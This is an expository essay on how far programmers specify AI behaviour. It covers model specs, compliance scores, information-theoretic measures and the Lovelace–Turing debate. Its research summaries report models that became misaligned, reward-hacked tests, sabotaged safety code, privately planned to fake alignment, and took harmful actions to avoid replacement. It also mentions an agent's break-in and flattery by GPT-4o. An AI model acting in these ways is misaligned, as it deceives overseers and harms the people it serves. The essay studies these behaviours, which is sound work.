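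**Pretraining.** The network learns to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before. Developers don't normally use the behaviour document here, but they can. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage after pretraining in which a model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its specification. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

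The cheese conversations were consistent with both values, just as three rows of the OR table are also consistent with XOR. Here, a written text supplied the inductive bias that determined which value the model learned.

In fine-tuning, a model trains on examples of good answers. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude uses Anthropic's constitution to write many kinds of synthetic training data. People write the principles, a model turns them into examples, and training on those examples adjusts the weights. Each step involves an interpretation that no person wrote out in full.

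**Reinforcement learning.** The model answers a prompt x with some text y, a grader gives the answer a score r(x, y), and training changes the weights θ to increase the average score,

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

The grader can be another language model that uses the document. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, mentions that Anthropic uses the constitution to rank responses and generate synthetic data. But the document does not appear in the training formula. Training favours whatever scores highly, so if the grader misreads a principle, the model learns the misreading. On programming tasks, the score often comes from automatic tests, which check the code without using any principles.

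Instructions given while a model is in use change its behaviour without changing its weights. If a developer sets up a bot to answer only in a single haiku and a user asks for three, the bot should write one, because the Spec ranks developers above users. This ranking also makes the developer's hidden instructions powerful. Chan recalls in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that an unauthorised change to the instructions of xAI's model Grok led it to make frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025.

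Written principles specify a model's behaviour least where they conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on a very large set of scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate values, and found more than 70,000 in which the models diverged significantly. Worked examples are supposed to help with such cases. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples several considerations support the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do when the considerations conflict.

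### Scores

OpenAI released its own test in March 2026, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). The test uses 596 short conversations, written with the help of language models, that cover 225 clauses of the Spec. At least one researcher reviewed each conversation. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers from 1 to 7, using the Spec, the conversation and a note on what compliance meant in that case. The researchers took the median of five scores for each answer and counted only 6 and 7 as compliant.

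GPT-4o, from 2024, complied with the Spec in 72 percent of cases. The rate was 80 percent for o3, 82 for GPT-5 Instant, 89 for GPT-5 Thinking, 84 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 87 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe attribute a little of the increase to judging old models by a newer Spec. They used simple, everyday requests without tricks and did not weight them by importance or real-world frequency, so 87 percent does not mean that 13 in 100 real conversations will contain a violation.

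Outside researchers have run harder tests. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted rules from behaviour documents and wrote four probes for each: a plain request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. A Claude model judged the answers. The results below cover only rules from each model's own developer that use binding wording, such as "must" or "may not".

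| Model | Document | Probes violated | Rules broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Model Spec | 58 of 160 (36.2%) | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | Constitution | 3 of 87 (3.4%) | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku | Constitution | 0 of 88 | 0% |

GPT-4o is sixteen months older than the tested version of the Spec, so Rhodes and Singer also ran half of the probes on GPT-5.5, which is newer than that version. GPT-5.5 violated the Spec on 31.7 percent of the binding probes, compared with 41.5 percent for GPT-4o.

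These violation rates are rough. When Rhodes and Singer had models from Google and OpenAI re-judge a sample of the answers, GPT-4o's rate was 22.5 percent with one judge and 42.5 percent with the other, although the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. Extracting a rule tends to strip its qualifications, which inflates the rates. Leaving out rules that can only be tested by requesting prohibited content also inflates them, since models usually follow those rules.

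GPT-4o scored 12.3 points higher on Anthropic's constitution than on OpenAI's Spec. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with no connection to either document, showed the same 12.3-point gap, which suggests that the constitution is easier to satisfy. After allowing for that, Rhodes and Singer could not distinguish any model's advantage on its own developer's document from zero. Much of the conduct described in these documents, such as honesty and care, is what any developer would want and what plenty of human writing recommends. A model could therefore comply well even if its own developer's document had little effect on it. The cheese experiment shows that such a text can change behaviour, but the scores don't measure how much it did so in a commercial model.

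*SpecEval*, an earlier audit by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an average of 84 percent on the constitution of the time. None of the scores above are for the October 2026 Spec, and OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In March, OpenAI had given four reasons for such gaps: training lags behind the text, it sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, it can't cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons. Three series of experiments show what training can teach by accident.

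### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 percent.

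Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code was identical in both settings, with or without the request, so the damage came from what giving it to an unsuspecting user implied about the assistant.

The researchers specified every training example but neither specified nor foresaw the resulting behaviour. Before releasing the paper, they asked other researchers to rate a list of possible findings that included the real ones, and these researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. The journal version, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports the effect in several models, with misaligned answers in up to about half of cases for the more capable GPT-4.1.

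Later work partly explains the effect. Pretraining exposes a model to text from many kinds of characters, including malicious ones, and fine-tuning on sabotaged code may strengthen the patterns that produce malicious characters in general. In June 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found supporting evidence in GPT-4o, where they identified a pattern of internal activity typical of text from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

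Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got the same broad effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. They then tried to produce a model that gave bad medical advice but was otherwise normal, and succeeded only when they added a penalty for changes in behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training tended to produce the general solution because it fitted the examples better for a given size of change to the weights. This is another case of inductive bias, and here it led to behaviour that the people who chose the data didn't want.

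### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible sign of it. They instructed a "teacher", GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The original model named the owl 12 percent of the time when asked for its favourite animal, while the student named it more than 60 percent of the time.

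Misalignment also passed from teacher to student. When the teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code, students trained on its number lists gave misaligned answers about 10 percent of the time, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. For students of ordinary teachers, the rate was below 1 percent.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers cannot be a code that any reader could learn. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains the role of the shared starting point, and a simplified version is short. Let both models start from the same weights, and let the teacher's trait be a small change to them, Δ_T. The student trains to match the teacher's outputs on any inputs x at all. If J(x) is the table of derivatives that gives the effect of each weight on each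 output, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J(x)Δ_T. One small training step of size η on the squared difference then changes the student's weights by

Δ_S ≈ η Σₓ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ_T

and multiplying this by the teacher's change gives

Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ η Σₓ ‖J(x)Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, and it usually moves at least partly in the same direction, whatever the inputs are about. The theorem covers only one small step. Real fine-tuning takes many steps and uses sampled text instead of the full outputs, so the theorem makes the experimental result plausible but doesn't predict its size.

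Later in 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the transfer to a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Leaving these places out of the training mostly stopped the transfer, and rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. Subliminal learning is therefore fragile, but it matters when a model writes training data for related models. Someone could check every line of that data against the behaviour document and approve it all, and the student could still acquire something the document forbids.

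### Habits learned from flawed rewards

Betley's team chose harmful examples on purpose. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied "reward hacking", a failure that can arise unintentionally, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. For instance, a program can end its own test early with a signal that means success, so the grader records a pass.

The researchers took a pretrained model, trained it further on documents describing such hacks, and then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it also got worse on tests unrelated to cheating on code, which measured behaviour the reward did not cover. When they asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage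 the work 12 percent of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning included a plan to appear aligned while pursuing something else.

Their explanation resembles the one for insecure code. In human writing, people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, and the model had learned that association before it learned to cheat. They tested this idea by adding a line to the training instructions that said cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated as much as before, but the broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. As in the computer security class example, training on the same act caused less misalignment when the act no longer implied bad character.

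The set-up limits what one can infer about ordinary training. The researchers supplied the documents about hacks and selected the vulnerable tasks, and Anthropic did not release the model. Still, the reward was real, and its designers had meant it to measure good code.

### Can developers train the failures away?

A developer could reply that these are laboratory accidents, that models mostly do what the documents describe, and that engineers can trace and fix the exceptions. Guo and Wolfe's scores support the claim that models mostly follow the documents for everyday requests. A case from April 2025 supports the claim that exceptions can be traced and fixed. An update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it within days and traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings.

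Better use of the specification can also prevent failures. Li and colleagues tested models as company email agents that read that they may be replaced and could try to prevent it through harmful actions, such as leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations, very different from this test. Combining synthetic documents about the specification with fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Fine-tuning on examples that included reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48 and 14 percent, although with much more data it matched the combined method in one of the models.

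The wording of the specification also made a difference. Li and colleagues compared a specification of five bare rules with one that also explained the reasons for them. Some models justified harmful acts by reinterpreting their safety rules. In one model, adding the explanations reduced this from 20 percent to 2 percent, while splitting the rules into detailed sub-rules reduced it only to 12 percent.

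The reply leaves out that developers can only fix the problems they find. When MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model standard safety training based on chat conversations, it behaved well in chat but remained misaligned on longer tasks where it acted on its own. Someone who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked. CNA links the October update to growing scrutiny after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Chan adds that users may not notice some violations, such as manipulation, and that test conversations can miss what happens in very long ones. OpenAI has begun to estimate how often safety-relevant behaviour occurs on prompts that resemble real traffic, which should help with common failures. But a rare violation, occurring in one conversation out of 10,000, would still happen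 100,000 times in a billion conversations.

So the reply holds up well for ordinary requests and for failures already identified, but it is much weaker for behaviour that nobody has thought to test. Each of the three laboratory effects was in that category until someone ran the experiment. Microsoft plans to test 15 basic behaviours, and according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), one of its own models generated the examples. Chan also warns that a developer under pressure to publish high adherence scores can raise them by making the document vaguer or by leaving out the behaviours that are hardest to train.

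## Can the programmer's share be measured?

Anthropic's constitution for Claude fills 84 pages, while the training text for a large language model can run to 10 terabytes, or about ten million books. Comparing these lengths is the most obvious way to estimate how much of a system people wrote on purpose. Page counts are crude because a document can repeat itself, but the idea has an exact version.

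The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because one line of code prints it. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. Switching to another programming language changes K by no more than a fixed amount, whatever x is.

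### The description-length bound

Suppose a training program p turns data d and a seed s into a trained system x. Take the shortest description of each ingredient, put the three end to end, and add a short instruction: unpack these, run p on d with seed s, and output the result. All of this together is a program that outputs x, so the shortest program for x cannot be longer:

K(x) ≤ K(p) + K(d) + K(s) + c

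The constant c is the length of the added instruction. A seed usually takes 32 or 64 bits, which is negligible. If the code is 100 kilobytes and the data 10 terabytes, the code is one part in a hundred million.

The bound assumes that the same ingredients always give the same result, which is not true of all hardware. Computers round after each addition, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) typically differ in the last digit. When many processors compute a sum together, the order of the additions can depend on which processor finishes first. To reproduce the exact weights, the description then also needs a record h of that order, which adds K(h) to the right-hand side. If each of a trillion additions contributes one bit, the record could take 125 gigabytes. But a program can always store the weights and print them, which takes only 20 gigabytes for 10 billion weights of 16 bits each.

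This second limit shows a problem with the figure of one part in a hundred million. A 20-gigabyte network can hold at most 0.2 percent of 10 terabytes, so most of the data cannot be stored in it. The figure compares the size of the program with the size of the data, and their sizes may have little to do with how much each contributed to the result.

Counting bits can also overstate the program's influence. The code for the AND neuron might be 4,000 bits long, while the right answers in its table take 4 bits. The program then makes up 99.9 percent of the bits, but two of the four bits in the table determine whether the neuron learns AND or OR.

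Nobody can calculate K exactly for a real network. Compression gives an upper bound, but a lower bound is much harder to establish. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, cite a theorem by Gregory Chaitin which implies that any given system of mathematics has a limit above which it cannot prove the K of any particular object to be. That limit is often no more than a few thousand.

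Systems that learn by self-play are the hardest case for description length. AlphaZero received the rules of chess and no human games, so d is almost empty and the bound attributes nearly everything to the program. Yet nobody could work out AlphaZero's openings by reading its code. K does not count running time, so it leaves out the computation needed to get from the rules to good play. Description length therefore gives some information about what determined AlphaZero's play, but very little about what its programmers specified or foresaw.

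### Counting the computation

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that takes time into account. The logical depth of x is the running time of the fastest program that outputs x and is at most b bits longer than the shortest one:

depth_b(x) = min { time(q) : q outputs x and |q| ≤ K(x) + b }

The allowance b prevents a very slow program from determining the depth just because it is one bit shorter than a quick one. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow because the near-shortest program already contains the list and only has to print it. A deep object has a short description, but computing the object from that description takes a long time.

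Bennett wanted to distinguish a system that is merely capable of complex behaviour from one in which the behaviour has occurred. AlphaZero's code is capable of producing a strong player before training, and after 44 million games it has produced one. The trained network probably has much greater logical depth than the code, although the bound allows it to be hardly any more complex. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) offers logical depth as a general answer to the question in its title.

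Depth is as hard to calculate as K, since someone might always find a short program that produces the same network quickly. It also counts steps without dividing them into shares. It can show that a run took a lot of computation, but the programmer decided how long the run would last.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that researchers can estimate. They call it epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and it is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. Imagine sending someone a large set of data by first sending a model that predicts it, then the corrections where the model is wrong. For data X and a time limit T, choose the program P that makes the total as short as possible:

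P* = the P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)], among programs that run within time T

Epiplexity is the length of the best model, S_T(X) = |P*|. The other term, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the part that still looks random. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because no model helps predict them. A repeating pattern has little of either quantity. The output of a good random-number generator looks entirely random to an observer who lacks the time to work out its seed, even though a short program produced it.

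The loss during training gives a rough estimate of how much a network has learned. Suppose a network needs 8, 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits to encode five successive examples, and the finished network would need 2 bits for each. The estimate is the excess, 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 bits. A more rigorous method is to train a second network on examples generated by the first. Its estimates are usually several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

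The main experiments tested whether computation alone can create structure to learn. A cellular automaton is a row of on-off cells that all update together, each according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits can specify any one of them. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates from a random start. The amount there was to learn differed greatly between three rules, although their programs are equally long. Rule 15 produced a simple pattern with little epiplexity, which the networks learned quickly. The networks could not predict Rule 30's output at all, so it had high apparent randomness and no epiplexity. Rule 54 produced a mixture of structure and apparent randomness, and the networks kept finding more structure as they trained for longer.

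In another experiment, the researchers hid some of the starting cells. The program that generated the data only had to apply the rule, but the network also had to infer the hidden cells. It learned more structure than when no cells were hidden. A trained network can therefore contain methods that were not in the program that generated its data.

The order of the data also mattered. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games, giving either the moves first or the final position first. The games were the same, so the two datasets had almost the same description length, but putting the position first made the data harder to predict and gave it higher epiplexity. After further training, both groups of networks solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those that had seen the position first were significantly better at judging who was ahead. Among natural data, text had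 the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then small photographs, whose information was more than 99 percent unpredictable detail.

Epiplexity explains how AlphaZero could learn so much from so little: a player with limited time cannot extract the strategy of chess from the rules without doing the computation. But it doesn't measure the programmer's share. The estimates leave out the information needed to describe the parts the programmer wrote (the architecture, the starting weights and the training algorithm), on the grounds that it is small and constant. The result also depends on the time limit. With rule 54, epiplexity rose with the available compute until networks had enough to simulate the rule step by step, then fell abruptly.

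### How much can feedback convey?

People also shape a system through feedback, and the limits of this influence are easier to calculate. Turing noted that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, each one gives the pupil at most one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", would be hit many times. Turing concluded that a learning machine also needs "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which the teacher can give it orders.

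A score can carry more than one bit. In the ten-junction maze, half of all routes score 0, a quarter score 1, an eighth score 2, and so on, so the score of a random route carries almost exactly 2 bits. A person who understood the scores could find the exit in six tries on average, because a score of 4 means that the first four turns are right and the fifth is wrong. The simple search that flips one turn at random takes about 50 tries to gain the same 10 bits, so it uses only a small part of the information the fitness function supplies.

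In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated that natural selection adds at most about one bit of information per generation if the population doubles between rounds of selection. Keeping the better half of a population is like answering one yes-or-no question. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends a similar limit of roughly log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the average number of offspring per pair of parents, so the limit is one bit when each pair has four offspring.

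In 1999, the physicist David MacKay calculated that a population that mixes its genes can gain on the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the number of bits in the genome, compared with about one bit from mutation alone. In his model, a genome's fitness is its number of good bits. If G is 10,000, random genomes average 5,000 good bits with a standard deviation of 50, so breeding only from the better half raises the average by about 40. Mixing the genes restores the variation, so the next generation can gain about as much again.

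Worden objects that real fitness is more like a product than a sum, because an organ with one missing part may not work at all. The objection is strong in biology but weaker for genetic algorithms, whose programmers can choose a fitness function that adds up separate parts, as in the Weasel program. The maze is closer to what Worden describes, because one wrong turn makes all the later turns useless.

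The amount also depends on what counts as information. By Kimura's formula, selection creates log₂(1/p) bits when a type with frequency p takes over the population. If the rarer of two types starts at 1 in 1,024 and takes over, selection has created 10 bits. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that a system with two possible states can hold at most one bit. Both figures make sense because they have different baselines. One bit is enough to record which type won, while the 10 bits measure how unlikely the rarer type was to take over without selection, which was a 1 in 1,024 chance.

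Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, make the baseline explicit by comparing evolution with selection to evolution without it. They define the information as

D = Σ ψ(u) log₂ [ψ(u)/φ(u)]

where ψ(u) and φ(u) are the probabilities of outcome u with and without selection. They prove that the gain per generation cannot exceed a limit set by the population size and the variation in fitness. If all candidates are equally fit, as in the maze when only the exit earns a reward and no route reaches it, selection adds nothing.

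**Reinforcement learning.** The calculation in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from an AI company, applies to policy-gradient training, a common way of training language models with rewards. An episode is one attempt at a task. Each attempt changes the weights by a direction multiplied by a single number, the advantage A, which measures how much better the attempt scored than others at the same task. The direction comes from the model's own answer, so only A carries new information about the reward function R. For an update G, this gives

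I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A)

The left side is the information the update carries about the reward function, and H(A) is the uncertainty in the advantage. When the reward is a simple pass or fail, H(A) is about one bit per episode. A run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each can supply at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million episodes, which allows up to 5.3 million bits. Other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more from each episode, for instance by training the system to predict what it will observe.

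*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from Oxford University's AIGI research group, compares how much information a model gets from reinforcement learning and from pretraining. In pretraining, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) supplies up to 16 bits at first and perhaps 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning, a long task may take 10,000 to a million tokens to produce one pass or fail. That result supplies a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 90 percent, it supplies 0.47 bits.

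Despite these limits on what feedback can teach, a few bits can change behaviour a great deal. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 adjustable numbers, 208 bits in all, in a language model with more than seven billion weights. With rewards for correct answers, the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 76 to 91 percent. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it to only 83 percent. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) suggests that rewards supply few bits, but that all of them concern success in the task. This works if pretraining has already brought the model close to the desired behaviour. AlphaZero, which had no pretraining, needed millions of games.

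A short update also leaves little room for memorising answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses similarly short updates to prove a minimum accuracy on new problems. The proven minimums are within 6 to 11 percent of the measured accuracy.

Behaviour can change even when feedback carries no information about the task. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a language model's answers at random. In one version of the model, saved soon after its developers switched to higher-quality training text, average accuracy on arithmetic problems rose by 26.8 percentage points from 13.5 percent. Four of the eight runs ended between 59 and 77.5 percent. The effect was erratic, and among other versions from the same stage of training, the worst average result was a loss of 11.8 points.

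Mao and colleagues think the model already had the relevant abilities and that random rewards sometimes reinforced them. In a related test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. The best of 32 runs still reached 68.5 percent when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but no run exceeded 23 percent without it. So although the number of bits in the feedback limits what a teacher can convey, it does not limit how much behaviour can change.

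### Changing one ingredient at a time

A more direct approach is to run experiments on the ingredients: change the code, the data or the seed, keep the other two the same, and measure how far the behaviour moves. If B(p, d, s) is the behaviour that results from a given program, data and seed, then

effect of the data = share of test inputs on which B(p, d, s) and B(p, d′, s) differ

Replacing the AND neuron's table with the OR table changes two of its four answers, while changing its learning rate changes none. The studies that trained many networks with different seeds also used this method and found effects ranging from negligible to very large.

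The timing of a change also matters. Making the trained AND neuron fire only above zero makes its answer for the input 11 wrong, but if the programmer makes the same change before training, the weights adjust to it and all four answers are correct.

The result also depends on which alternative the experimenter picks. The obvious alternative to a seed is another random number, and one can often collect another sample of data from the same source, but there is no standard way to choose another program. Changing one setting might have no effect, and deleting the program would leave no behaviour at all, so the programmer's measured effect could be almost any size.

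Even with the alternatives fixed, there may be no unique percentage for each ingredient. Mao and colleagues took two versions of a model, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later. Each version wrote a set of answers, and the researchers assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both versions on both sets, with 16 runs for each combination. The average gains in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

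| Model in training | Answers from the earlier version | Answers from the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Later version | 4.5 | 13.7 |

Going from the top left to the bottom right adds 13.1 points. If the model changes first, it accounts for 3.9 of them (from 0.6 to 4.5), or 30 percent. If the answers change first, the model accounts for 10.8 (from 2.9 to 13.7), or 82 percent. Neither order is more correct. If the two effects simply added up, the bottom-right figure would be 6.8 and the order would make no difference. The remaining 6.9 points come from combining the two changes.

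Averaging the two orders gives the model 56 percent. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It gives a single number only because people have agreed to average. That number would change with a different pair of models or sets of answers, and it is only approximate because each combination had just 16 runs and their results varied so much.

The percentages need not add up to a meaningful total. In an extreme case, training the neuron on the table for NAND instead of AND changes all four answers. Keeping the AND table but adding a line of code that reverses the trained neuron's output also changes all four. With both changes, the neuron computes AND as before, so changes to the data and the code that each have an effect of 100 percent separately have no effect together.

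An experiment can show that one design choice works better than another, even if it cannot show what percentage of the behaviour came from that choice. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three reward functions for a small language model that looks up answers with a search tool, and kept the rest of the training recipe the same. Rewarding only exact matches gave the worst results with all three random seeds. Which of the other two reward functions was better depended on the seed.

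### The measures side by side

The table applies each measure to the ten-junction maze, to a network trained on 60,000 small pictures of digits, and to AlphaZero playing chess. The entries for logical depth are judgements, since nobody can calculate it.

| Measure | Maze search | Digit classifier | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | Nearly all in the program, which includes the maze; the route adds at most 10 bits | Nearly all in the data: about 47 megabytes of pictures, against a few kilobytes of code | Nearly all in the program, which includes the rules |
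| Logical depth | Shallow, since a program can just print ten letters | Uncertain, but probably deeper than the route | Probably very deep: short code and 44 million games |
| Epiplexity | Almost none in a single ten-letter route | The structure that links pictures to labels, which the loss curve can estimate | Potentially large, because computation creates structure that the rules do not show |
| Feedback limit | About 2 bits from the score of a random route | Up to 3.3 bits per label, or about 200,000 bits in all | Up to 1.6 bits per result, or about 70 million bits in all, plus what the search works out from the rules |
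| Changing one ingredient | A new maze changes the route; a new seed changes the tries, but not the final route if only one leads out | Swapping the labels for 4 and 9 swaps those answers; a new seed changes some answers on unclear pictures | The rules of Go produce a player of a different game; measuring the effect of the seed would take repeated runs |

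## If the outcome is determined when the run starts, did the programmer specify it?

No measure gives a single figure for the programmer's share of a system's behaviour. According to an old argument, there is nothing to measure, because if the program, data, seed and hardware fix the outcome before the run starts, the run adds nothing and the whole outcome comes from whoever supplied them. People usually trace this argument to Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed.

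### What Lovelace wrote

In *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace wanted to prevent exaggerated ideas of the Analytical Engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She also claimed that it can follow analysis, or mathematical reasoning, but "has no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths", meaning that it cannot reach mathematical truths before people do.

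She thought the engine's greatest value might lie in calculations too long for anyone to carry out by hand, so she was not claiming that people would know its results in advance. Her example was the theory of the moon's motion. Several sets of hand calculations for about 295 numbers in that theory agreed exactly on only 101, and they disagreed about whether 14 were positive or negative. The engine would remove the errors of arithmetic, provided that someone knew which operations to perform and in what order. She also suggested that it might compose elaborate music if people could express the relations between notes in a suitable form. When she wrote that the engine makes available "what we are already acquainted with", she probably meant methods and formulas, since the numerical answers could be new to everyone.

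Lovelace's sentence about orders does not contain the word "only", though people often quote it as if it did. In *No Ghost in the Machine*, the former IBM programmer Halpern argues that she plainly meant "only" and also meant "all". On this reading, computers keep producing impressive results because people keep discovering how to order them to.

### The argument in three premises

Set out in full, the argument that the programmer specified everything looks like this:

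1. A program's output follows from the program and its inputs.
2. Whoever supplies the premises also supplies whatever follows from them.
3. The programmer supplied the program and the inputs.

If all three are true, nothing originates in the machine, and the programmer is the source of everything it does.

The first premise is close to Burck's claim in *Fortune* magazine (*Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, 1964) that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of its data and program. The premise is true if the inputs include everything that affects the run. For a large network, that includes the random seed and the order in which the processors finish their sums. For Bird and Layzell's evolved circuit, it also includes the radio waves in the room.

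That list is a problem for the third premise, because no programmer supplied the radio waves. Other people also supply many of the inputs. A language model learns from text by millions of writers who never heard of it, and its users type the prompts. So even if the other two premises are true, the argument leads back to many people and some non-human sources rather than to the programmer, and most of those people had no intentions about the system.

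A puzzle that Turing used for another purpose shows what is wrong with the second premise. The puzzle is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A short program can test each number from 51 upwards and stop at 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. The programmer wrote the test, which completely determines the answer, but neither wrote down 81 nor chose it. If "supplies" in the second premise means "specifies", the premise is false. If it means "determines", the premise is true but doesn't show that the programmer specified the outcome.

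The programmer arguably did ask for 81, under another description. Someone who orders the cheapest dish on the menu has ordered the soup if the soup is cheapest, even without knowing it. This account fits many programs, including a search for the exit of a maze. It does not fit the models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code, which later produced text recommending that AI enslave humans. The researchers had not asked for that under any description.

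### Turing's replies

Turing considered a version of Lovelace's objection that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He answered that machines surprised him very often, mainly because he calculated what to expect hurriedly and carelessly. He expected a critic to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and that the machine deserved no credit for it. He replied that being surprised requires just as much of a creative act when the cause is a person or a book.

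Many philosophers have found this appeal to surprise weak. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues called it "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, a judgement that Mind Matters (2020) repeats. In *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, Delacroix (2021) points out that Lovelace never mentioned surprise, and that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for originating something. An artist can break with accepted methods and surprise nobody, because nobody notices. Another person can startle an audience by exactly following instructions that someone else designed for that purpose. A toddler is not original just because his mother can rarely predict what he will do next.

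Delacroix also distinguishes trivial surprises, which come from people's limited ability to store and process information, from those that make people question their understanding of themselves or the world. Turing's surprises from guessing voltages wrong are of the trivial kind. Halpern adds that surprise is unreliable evidence. When a magician promises to make an elephant vanish, the audience is surprised if it vanishes and would be at least as surprised if it didn't.

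These objections rule out surprise as a test of originality, because surprise is a fact about the observer. Surprise can still show that an observer did not foresee the outcome. Turing set a slightly stricter test in a 1951 BBC broadcast, which Delacroix quotes. If a program did something interesting that its makers had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated the behaviour, rather than that it was already implicit in the program. This test still makes originality depend on what the makers happened to anticipate.

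Turing's other reply does not depend on surprise. He thought the objection came from a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the assumption that a mind that has a fact immediately has all its consequences. People who assume this see no value in "the mere working out of consequences from data and general principles". Turing is directly disputing the second premise. Someone can know the rules of chess without knowing the best move, and Lovelace's hopes for the moon's motion likewise depended on the difference between having a method and having its results.

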